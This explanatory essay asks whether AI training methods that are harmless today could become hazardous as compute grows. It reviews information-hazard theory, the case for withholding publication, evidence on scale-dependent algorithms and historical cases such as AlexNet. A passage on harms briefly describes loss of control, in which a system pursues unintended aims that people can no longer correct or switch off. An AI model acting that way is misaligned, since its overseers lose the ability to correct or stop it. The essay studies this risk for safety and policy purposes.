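# Risks of publishing algorithms that only become dangerous once future compute arrives

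## What does it mean for a published algorithm to become dangerous later?

An algorithm is a method of calculation described fully enough for others to implement. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers model designs, training methods, and techniques for getting more out of an existing model. AI researchers have long published such methods openly. Some of these methods do little on the computers that exist when the paper comes out but much more on the larger computers that follow, and by then nobody can take the paper back. People who worry about a particular paper tend to ask what a reader could do with it today, but for these methods the answer changes with time.

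### Algorithms, compute and weights

Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run a system. Developers usually count it in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's blog summary of the report. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need over 3,000 years to complete a run of that size, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips.

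During training, a program feeds a model a huge set of examples and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. Running the model means applying the finished weights to a new input. A single run takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, although many recent models also use a good deal of compute to work through intermediate steps before they answer.

Publishing a method gives the recipient something different from releasing weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compares what a thief would gain from each, and much the same comparison holds for the reader of a public paper. Someone with the weights of a leading model can run it at once and adapt it to new purposes without doing the research. Someone with a training method needs compute, data and engineers before it yields a model,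 but can then apply it to one generation of models after another. The study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had obtained this technique before its inventors published it would have had no usable model, but could have improved every language model they went on to train.

Methods are also much smaller than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most important ones, including the attention mechanism that most current language models are based on, are compact enough to leak in a casual conversation. People who study released weights can also recover some of the techniques that went into the model.

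### Hazards that change with time

The general term for this danger is information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out alone, and an attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. A published algorithm can come to pose all three hazards. Its code is data, its central trick is an idea, and a later paper showing that the trick works on new machines draws attention to it.

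Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response, since the benefits of the information may far outweigh its harms. Writers on AI took up the concern some years later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warned that sharing all new algorithms by default strengthens the tools available to malicious actors, and *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) applied Bostrom's definition to machine-learning findings.

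The clearest advice about timing comes from biosecurity. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) observed that information can become more or less hazardous over time, for example when misusing it depends on a technique that is about to become much cheaper. They advise researchers to assess the future hazard as well as the present one by considering what the information will make possible given likely trends. They add that uncertainty about the size of a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. By the same reasoning, anything that clarifies the hazard is very valuable.

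*Bioinfohazards*, an online essay by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish on sharing biological research, treats this pattern as its own category, "information vulnerable to future advances". Its real-world example is a pathogen's genome that was put online before the technology to exploit it had become cheap. The essay suggests that authors ask whether the information could be dangerous in 5, 10 or 100 years, and weigh the answer against how useful the information is and how soon it would become public anyway.

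Lewis and colleagues also compare misuse to a puzzle. A dangerous project often needs several pieces of information, and each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown. Compute is an unusual missing piece because it isn't secret and the chip industry keeps supplying more of it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the training compute of leading AI models has grown roughly fivefold a year. At that pace, a method that needs a hundred times the compute of today's largest run would first become usable in a little under three years, and later for anyone with a smaller budget.

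### What counts as a latent hazard

A latent hazard is an information hazard that is small when the information is published and grows as some other input, here compute, becomes available. Suppose a new training method produces a model no better than older methods would at 10²² FLOP, but at 10²⁷ FLOP produces one that can break into well-defended computer networks. The paper describing the method would become dangerous once somebody could assemble 10²⁷ FLOP, even though its contents hadn't changed.

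A latent hazard may be hard to recognise as well as small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of where gains in training efficiency came from, notes that innovations whose benefit depends on scale may look modest in small experiments, so researchers struggle to identify the important ones before committing substantial compute. An author who publishes a latent hazard may therefore believe the result is minor.

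Many hazardous publications are dangerous on the day they appear, because readers already have everything else they need to misuse them. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a flaw in a banking program, which one person can exploit as soon as they know of it. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, which only a large, state-like actor can build, even with perfect knowledge. A latent hazard is at first closer to the nuclear case, but smaller actors become able to exploit it as the missing resource gets cheaper.

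Released model weights differ from a published algorithm because the developer has already spent the training compute, and anyone who receives the weights benefits from it. Evaluators can run the model before release and measure what it does, though it can still become more dangerous later as people find new ways to adapt it. They can't do the same for a method that nobody has yet tried at large scale, because there is no model to test.

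Latent hazard is most easily confused with hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines this as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Once one such system exists, many probably do, because owners can switch their existing machines to the new software. In a latent hazard, the algorithm exists before the hardware that makes it dangerous. AI Impacts also describes this order. If the software comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful systems may be very expensive and therefore stay rare for a time. Shor's algorithm, a code-breaking method for quantum computers, is the best-known example of an algorithm that preceded its hardware, though it comes from outside AI. Shor published it when no machine could run it. Hardware overhang also provides an argument for publishing early, while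 compute is scarce and its users can adjust gradually.

### Which harms are at issue

Deliberate misuse is the most familiar harm. A criminal group or a hostile state takes a method from the literature, trains a model with it and uses the model to attack people or computer systems. A lack of compute may stop such actors for years, but not permanently. Methods for improving a finished model become usable sooner than methods for training one from scratch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single them out for this reason, since a small team could use them to strengthen a model whose weights are already public.

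People can also cause harm without intending to. Crawford and colleagues distinguish bad actors from careless ones, who use an idea without understanding or caring about the damage it could do. In AI, the harms from carelessness include loss of control, in which a developer builds a system that pursues aims nobody intended and that people can no longer correct or switch off. Even a leading laboratory with good intentions could cause this harm, since it might be the first to have enough compute and might mishandle the result.

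The remaining harm is faster racing between developers. Each published method that works better at scale raises the return on buying more compute, which may leave everybody less time for testing and precautions. Bostrom described a military version of this, in which a country far ahead of its rivals can lose by continuing to develop new weapons, because its discoveries leak and both sides get more destructive arms sooner.

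AI companies already withhold information that they believe would speed up their competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions show that Anthropic thought the information was valuable to rivals, but they don't establish how dangerous a faster race would be, because a company has commercial reasons to withhold such material whatever it thinks about safety.

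### The argument for withholding

The case for holding back a method that is harmless today rests on four premises:

1. The method's power grows with compute.
2. Enough compute will reach someone who would misuse or mishandle the method.
3. Publication gives that person the method sooner than they would otherwise have it.
4. The added harm exceeds what publication gives to defence and to other uses.

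Together, these premises imply that the author should not publish, or at least not yet. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For instance, if a method stops improving at larger scales, there is no reason to keep it secret, however quickly compute spreads.

A new method's benefit grows with compute, in the sense that matters here, only if its advantage over older methods widens, since bigger computers improve models built with the older methods too. Whether it widens may depend on scales that nobody has tried. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that techniques it classes as compute-dependent did nothing or made results slightly worse in a small model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case theoretically, in which better algorithms raise capability proportionally only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute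 stops growing, capability eventually stagnates, and even a sudden leap in algorithm quality brings only a limited gain until more compute accumulates. An algorithm published under those conditions could go unused at first and become useful later.

The premise about who gets the compute combines a forecast of how access will spread with a judgement about what people would do with it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of more efficient methods. Training a model to a given level of performance takes less investment (the access effect), and a fixed investment buys higher performance (the performance effect). A large investor therefore reaches a given capability first, and an actor with a moderate budget reaches it later, when the large investor is already well ahead. The premise requires that at least one person or organisation in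 this sequence would do harm, intentionally or by mistake. That actor need not be the first to obtain the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that someone who steals a method but lacks the compute to use it can pass it on to someone who has the compute.

Whether publication makes a method available sooner depends on when others would have discovered it anyway. A method's shelf life, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it, is how long it keeps its special value, which depends partly on how soon another party discovers it independently. Lewis and colleagues add that a few highly sophisticated adversaries probably know an easy discovery already or will make it themselves, while many unskilled ones might never make it without help.

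Suppose a method is published in year 0 and a dangerous actor gets enough compute to use it in year *c*. Without publication, the actor would have learned of it in year *r*, through rediscovery or a leak. Publication then adds *r* − *c* years of danger if *r* is later than *c*, and none if it is earlier. For example, if the compute arrives in year 8, publishing adds four years of danger when the method would otherwise have stayed unknown until year 12, and none when others would have found it in year 5. This calculation does not include the possibility that other researchers may improve the published method in the meantime and so make *c* earlier.

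The last premise compares the added harm with the benefits of publication. Most readers of an AI paper want it for ordinary science and commerce, and they lose something if it never appears. Defenders may lose as well. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) asks whether publishing research does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. It warns AI researchers against simply importing another field's disclosure habits, because the balance varies so much between fields. Lewis and colleagues describe a case that shows how secrecy can weaken defence. In 2013 the discoverers of what they took to be a new toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they had found that existing antitoxins did not work against it. This also limited how many research groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted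 the original finding.

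## Do some algorithms gain more than others from extra compute?

Experiments on language models suggest that a few methods increase their advantage over older ones as compute grows, and that these few account for much of the progress of the past decade. The size of the effect is uncertain because most of the experiments used very small models.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare two training algorithms by how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. If the old algorithm needs 300 units and the new one needs 100, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Earlier work usually gave each algorithm a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. One small experiment is enough to measure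 f if it is the same at every C, but if f changes with C, the algorithm is scale-dependent, and the gain measured at one level of compute may be a poor guide to the gain at another.

Scaling laws show when f changes. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the compute, data and size used to train it. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Some of this error is irreducible, since no model could guess every word that a person will write. The rest tends to fall as a power of compute. Suppose the reducible errors are:

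- old method: a·C^(−α)
- new method: b·C^(−β)

Here a and b are constants, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly the error falls as compute grows. To find the gain, give the new method only C/f(C) and set the two errors equal:

b·(C/f(C))^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Solving for f(C) gives:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

When α equals β, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is constant. When β is larger, the new method's error falls faster than the old method's, and the gain keeps growing as long as both laws hold. When β is smaller, the gain shrinks, and the new method eventually falls behind even if it did well in small experiments.

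As an invented example, let α/β be 0.75 and let the two curves cross at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The gain is then (C/10¹⁶)^0.25.

| Compute used by the old method | Compute the new method needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 0.32 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.2 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 100 |

A laboratory that tried this method with 10¹⁴ FLOP would find it about three times worse than its existing method and would probably drop it, even though the new method would cut the compute needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run by 99%.

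The table holds the old method's budget fixed. If a developer instead spends the full 10²⁴ FLOP on the new method, the old method would need about 460 times as much compute to match the resulting model. This multiple is larger than the compute saving in the table because the gap between the methods keeps widening above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the saving understates the new method's benefit to a developer with a large budget.

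### Where the gains in language models came from

The best-known estimate of overall progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. They warned that they had not seen a gain of that size in their data, and that recent innovations might do little for much smaller models.

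The statistical method Ho and colleagues used could reveal little about scale dependence. To estimate the effect of the transformer, the 2017 model design that most current language models use, they assumed that it lowers error by the same percentage at every compute budget, which means assuming that the old and new exponents are equal. They estimated a 4.6% reduction, equivalent to a compute gain of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. (A small change in error corresponds to a large change in compute because error falls so slowly as compute grows.) The estimated gain was 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵, but it stayed nearly constant mostly because of the assumption. They also tried versions of their overall model in which the exponents could vary, and these fitted the data about as well as the version they chose.

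Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of the 22,000 by experiment. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced its components one at a time with older or alternative versions, a procedure known as ablation. Then they measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same error. None of the changes was worth as much as a factor of two:

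- a better way of rescaling the numbers inside the network: 1.87
- a newer rule for adjusting the weights during training: 1.67
- rotary encoding, which tells the model where each word stands in the text: 1.44
- a newer activation function, the simple formula applied inside each layer: 1.17
- different schedules for the size of the training steps: under 1.05

These gains also overlap. When the team reverted four components together, the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older one, rather than the 3.55 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Adding the switch to transformers from the previous standard design brought the measured total to 7.9, against a predicted 21.7. Even with published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text and other changes the team could not test, the total at small scale was about 76, far below 22,000.

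The team then tested whether the gains grow with compute. The previous standard, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer processes all the pieces together. The team trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each family. The exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The ratio of the exponents is 0.72, so the invented example above is close to the measured case.

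The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to reach a reducible error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At 2017 training budgets, the curves imply a factor of about 77. But the older and newer transformers had almost the same scaling exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so the improvements since 2017 help by a similar factor at every size tested.

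The other scale-dependent change was a rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues (the Chinchilla paper) found that size and data should grow about equally. A formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues shows the two rules performing almost equally near 10¹⁹ FLOP, but switching to the later rule gives a gain of a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴.

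Extrapolating everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they obtain a total gain of about 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the new spending rule 3.7. All the scale-independent changes together contribute only 2.6. Measured on a logarithmic scale, where successive factors add up, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the same set of innovations might be worth only 20. (Earlier versions of the paper extrapolated further and gave larger totals, such as the 21,400 quoted in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a research group's commentary on the result.)

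This changes what the usual measurements of progress mean. When ever larger modern transformers are compared with an LSTM, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year. When the same models are compared with a plainer transformer, the gain stays at a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Some of what looked like a steady stream of inventions may therefore have been a single 2017 publication, the transformer, becoming more valuable as compute budgets grew. However, these gains are in predicting text, which is only loosely related to the capacity for harm.

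### Methods that make small models worse

In the invented example, the new method was worse than the old one at small budgets. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* offers some evidence that real methods can behave this way. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues sorted well-known innovations into two classes. Compute-independent methods help about equally at low and high budgets, while compute-dependent methods help little or do some harm at low budgets and give large benefits at high ones. The researchers classed the transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 20 to 50, and rotary encoding as compute-independent, with a gain of 1.7. The compute-dependent methods generally had larger gains.

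They then trained two versions of a small language model, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, for 50,000 steps each. Two of the compute-dependent methods changed the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate each word to the earlier ones. Sparse attention relates each word to only some of the earlier ones. In the smaller model its gain was 0.52, meaning that the unmodified model reached the same error with about half the compute. Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the finished model is running, had a gain of 0.67. In the larger model the gains rose to 0.96 for sparse attention and 0.93 for multi-query attention.

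These results support the classification only weakly. Neither method passed the break-even point on the reported figures, but those figures are not entirely consistent, because at the larger size both methods finished with a lower error than the unmodified model, which by the paper's definition should give a gain above 1. The combined gain from three of the supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger. They still helped, but a gain that nearly halves when the model roughly doubles in size is not strictly independent of compute. The results also cover only two model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend for either class.

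The sorting also rests partly on judgement. Sanderson and colleagues classify multi-query attention as compute-dependent largely because its memory savings matter more in big models, and sparse attention because very long texts take a lot of compute to process. These are sensible reasons to expect more use at scale, but they aren't measurements of f(C).

Estimates for the mixture-of-experts design differ more widely. This design, which dates back to 1991, has many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it and assumed a constant gain of 2 based on published comparisons. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7 to 11. Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain keeps rising with compute. If either is right, the 88% share is too low, because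 the largest improvement that the calculation treats as constant depends on scale.

Some methods instead lose their advantage as compute grows. Forethought describes a study of data filtering (removing poor text before training), which found that filtering helps at small budgets but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Large developers often run into this problem. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A poor result in a small experiment is also no sign that a method will do well with more compute, since most methods that fail in small experiments are presumably just bad.

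### How far to trust the extrapolation

The figure of 3,360 depends heavily on the difference between two fitted exponents. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent in the formula, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this range is too wide because the change also moves the curves away from the errors they had measured. In every version, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress, so the finding about which innovations mattered is more reliable than the estimate of how much they mattered.

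The paper also extrapolates a long way. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate with Besiroglu, points out in Epoch AI's essay that an earlier version of the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, yet the paper used them to infer gains at 10²³. The relationship between gains and scale may itself change with scale, so a straight line fitted to tiny models may not hold up to 10²³. Ho still thinks the results are considerable evidence for scale dependence, and concedes that his own earlier model assumed there was none.

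Comparing the exponents of LSTMs and transformers is only fair if both designs are well tuned at every size. The team searched for the best learning rate for each family and used one-layer LSTMs because two-layer ones did worse at these sizes. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and put very little effort into scaling LSTMs. If better settings exist for larger LSTMs, their measured exponent is too low and the transformer's growing advantage is partly an artefact of tuning. Similarly, researchers long believed that an older training rule was inherently bad for transformers, until careful tuning removed most of the gap.

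Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol, who in 2021 found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in speech modelling. They also cite studies in which changing the design or the training rule barely changed the scaling exponent. The LSTM result is the best measured example of scale dependence, but it may be unusual.

A different objection is that the progress came mainly from data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data gave a gain of 12.0 times and better model recipes a gain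 of 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent.

This conflicts less with the scale-dependence result than it seems. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, which contributes most of the 3,360. For the changes since then, both sets of experiments found only modest gains from model design in small models. Patel and Han also say that their budgets may have been too small to reveal gains that depend on scale. They think much of the work on model design served to stop very large training runs from breaking down, which brings little benefit to small runs that would not have broken down anyway. They add that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poorer text.

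Other measurements suggest that small and medium-sized models have improved a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by factors of up to 8,000. It attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute, with shared algorithmic progress contributing a factor of only 7.5. Those numbers include the effects of data and of techniques private to particular developers as well as algorithms, so they don't directly contradict the LSTM result, but they are evidence against the idea that nearly all progress requires bigger computers.

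Whether an algorithm's gain comes from better data or from scale affects when publishing it would create a risk. A recipe for selecting better training text helps someone with a modest budget straight away, so it is less likely to be a latent hazard than a method whose gain grows with compute. There is evidence that such scale-dependent methods exist, but not that they are common, because the whole case for them in language modelling rests on two changes, or three if the mixture-of-experts design is counted.

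### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

All of these figures concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many of the recent gains in capability come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on this stage that used more than 400,000 chip-hours of computing. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion weights on math problems whose answers a program could check.

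Performance here rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, rather than following the power laws of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each training recipe, with one number for the performance ceiling and others for how quickly the recipe approaches it. Many popular refinements changed only the speed, but some changed the ceiling. For instance, calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% of problems solved to 61%. Some methods that were ahead with little compute fell behind with more because their ceilings were lower.

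A ceiling is an extreme form of scale dependence. If the old recipe can never solve more than 52% of the problems and the new one solves 58%, no amount of compute lets the old recipe catch up. The compute-equivalent gain at the 58% level is infinite or undefined, a case Gundlach and colleagues also note. Early in training, however, the two recipes may perform similarly.

Reinforcement learning may also need a model of a certain quality before it works at all, because training can't strengthen correct answers that never occur. In these experiments the model made 16 attempts at each problem. If a weak model solves a given problem once in 10,000 tries, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed for only about one such problem in 600, so training has almost no correct answers to strengthen. If a better model solves it once in 100 tries, at least one attempt will succeed for about 15% of such problems.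 Millidge says reinforcement learning started to work when it did partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. He also credits better data for much of this.

Epoch AI's essay makes the same point about training on human feedback and training models to reason at length. Both would plausibly have been wasted effort on a model the size of GPT-2, but they became very important for much larger ones. The underlying ideas could have appeared earlier, and in some cases did. Forethought considers the evidence only suggestive. Nobody has published a clean curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, and one would be hard to produce because the result depends on everything done to the model beforehand. It is also unclear how to measure performance on problems unlike those in training, which is the ability that matters most.

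Reasoning models are a further complication because they use much of their compute at run time. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to such models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, but at a much higher cost per answer. The gain from a run-time method therefore depends on both the compute that went into the model and the compute available for each question. The tenfold estimate doesn't measure how the gain changes with either. A run-time method could become more useful to someone who never trains a large model if run-time compute gets cheaper or somebody else releases a better model.

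### What a small experiment can reveal

An author has to test a method with several amounts of compute to learn whether its advantage will grow. In the invented example, a single test at 10¹⁶ FLOP would show a tie, which is a gain of 1. Tests at 10¹⁵, 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP would show gains of 0.56, 1 and 1.8, a rise by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase in compute.

Such tests can take little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older chips. Unlike an author with a new method, though, they already knew which designs to compare and could draw on years of published experience in tuning transformers.

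Predicting the eventual size of the gain is much harder than spotting its direction. There are eight tenfold steps from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, so a gain that grows by a factor of 1.78 per step grows 100-fold overall. If the measured factor were 1.6, the forecast would be about 43-fold, and if it were 2.0, the forecast would be 256-fold. A modest error in a noisy small experiment therefore becomes a large error in the estimate of what a future reader could do with the method.

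Small experiments misled experts about how to spend training compute. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule partly to the small size of the models behind it, along with details such as which weights to count. By the formula given earlier, the wrong rule and the right one give nearly the same results around 10¹⁹ FLOP. An experimenter with that budget could have tested both carefully and concluded that the choice didn't matter.

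The transformer is a less troubling example, because people could see its value from the beginning. Sanderson and colleagues calculate from the original 2017 results that it matched the best rival translation system with less than a twentieth of the training compute. But nobody could tell from those results how much further the advantage would grow. A reviewer asked in 2017 to flag methods with unusual potential might well have picked the transformer, but would have had no good basis for predicting what it would make possible with a million times the compute.

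Fitted curves can help predict how much an algorithm will gain from extra compute, but only over short distances. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours from the first half, and the result followed the prediction closely. But they had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours of each run to get stable fits, and predicting the effect of doubling the compute is far easier than predicting the effect of multiplying it by a million. A well-funded laboratory could use their approach to choose which of several recipes to scale up next. If a method does nothing below some threshold of compute, small runs would show no improvement to fit a curve to, and the method's author would have to reason from how it works.

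## Which old algorithms became powerful once the hardware arrived?

Neural networks are the clearest case of published algorithms that benefited greatly from later hardware. Researchers had described the main components by 1989, but neural networks did not dominate computer vision until after 2012. Faster chips explain only part of the change, because the networks also needed large labelled datasets and several new techniques.

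### Neural networks before suitable hardware

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple formula to the next layer. The standard way to train a network is backpropagation. For each example, this algorithm works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Researchers invented it more than once. Sara Hooker, then at Google, lists versions from 1963, 1976 and the 1980s in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay on how hardware shapes research.

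Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, apply the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture, so they need far fewer weights than a network that connects every unit to every pixel. Kunihiko Fukushima published an early version around 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten postal codes. Their network had about 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misclassified 5% of the test digits.

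Deeper networks, with many more layers, should have given the best results, but researchers couldn't train them. Hooker attributes this largely to the processors of the time. An ordinary processor (CPU) carries out instructions one after another and fetches numbers from memory through a single channel. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which is much faster when a machine does many multiplications at once. Several groups built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most suited logic programs better than neural networks. The chips that did suit neural networks had too few buyers to pay for further development.

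A collection of essays from the early 1980s correctly argued that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware. Backpropagation's advocates had very high hopes for it, but when deep networks proved hard to train, many researchers concluded that training them from random starting weights was too difficult. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall this mistaken conclusion in a later prologue to the paper that revived the field.

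### Graphics chips and AlexNet

The parallel hardware eventually came from video games. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many simple calculations at once because a screen has many points to colour. Until 2007, using one for anything else meant rewriting the problem as graphics operations. That year, the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs. Many people were sceptical when Nvidia announced it in 2006, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

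The early results on graphics processors came from methods that people now rarely use. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Their graphics card was up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core CPU and could train a network of 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. The published deep belief networks they used for comparison had 1.6 million to 3.8 million weights.

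A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used the same model of card to train ordinary networks with plain backpropagation (*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, 2010). They suggested that nobody had already tried this with really big networks because deep networks had seemed no better than shallow ones, and because checking could take months. Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours. The card made training about 40 times faster, so the same run on a CPU would have taken around six months. The network misread 0.35% of the test digits in a standard collection, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method, which was more complicated.

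Cireşan and colleagues called backpropagation an "ancient algorithm" and suggested that hardware progress may matter more than progress in algorithms and software. But their method also relied on a newer technique: they kept stretching, rotating and distorting the training images, so the network rarely saw the same picture twice. They credited this with allowing the network to read unfamiliar digits despite its size.

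The decisive result came in 2012 from AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. It had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's network. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), they describe training it for five to six days on two gaming cards. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from their system's five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. (The winning entry averaged several networks, but a single one reached 18.2%.)

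AlexNet depended on three other things besides the cards:

- **Labelled data.** ImageNet, a collection of photographs that workers recruited online had sorted into categories, appeared in 2009. The contest used 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. Earlier labelled collections mostly had tens of thousands of images.
- **A new activation function.** The older formula inside each unit flattens out for large inputs, which slows learning. Krizhevsky and colleagues replaced it with one that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a smaller test, this version reached the same training error six times faster.
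- **Regularisation.** This means any technique that stops a network from merely memorising its examples. They shifted, mirrored and recoloured the images, and used dropout, a recent method that switches off half the units in certain layers at random during each training step.

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks with the older activation function. In an epilogue to the reprint, they called the dataset "the essential missing ingredient". They had also predicted in the original paper that their results would improve if they waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. By 2015, better hardware, deeper networks and many technical advances had cut the error by about two-thirds. The direction of progress was therefore fairly easy to foresee by 2012, once a large network had worked, but much harder to foresee in 1989.

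### Rerunning a 1989 network in 2022

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network. The original images appear to be lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking digits from a later collection. His laptop trained the network in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original workstation. He then changed one part at a time to see how far someone with the knowledge of 2022 could have improved the network.

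| Version | Misread digits out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 102 |
| Rerun with nearly the same methods | 82 |
| Rerun with seven times as much data | 54 |
| Rerun with modern training methods | 32 |
| Modern methods and the larger dataset | 24 |

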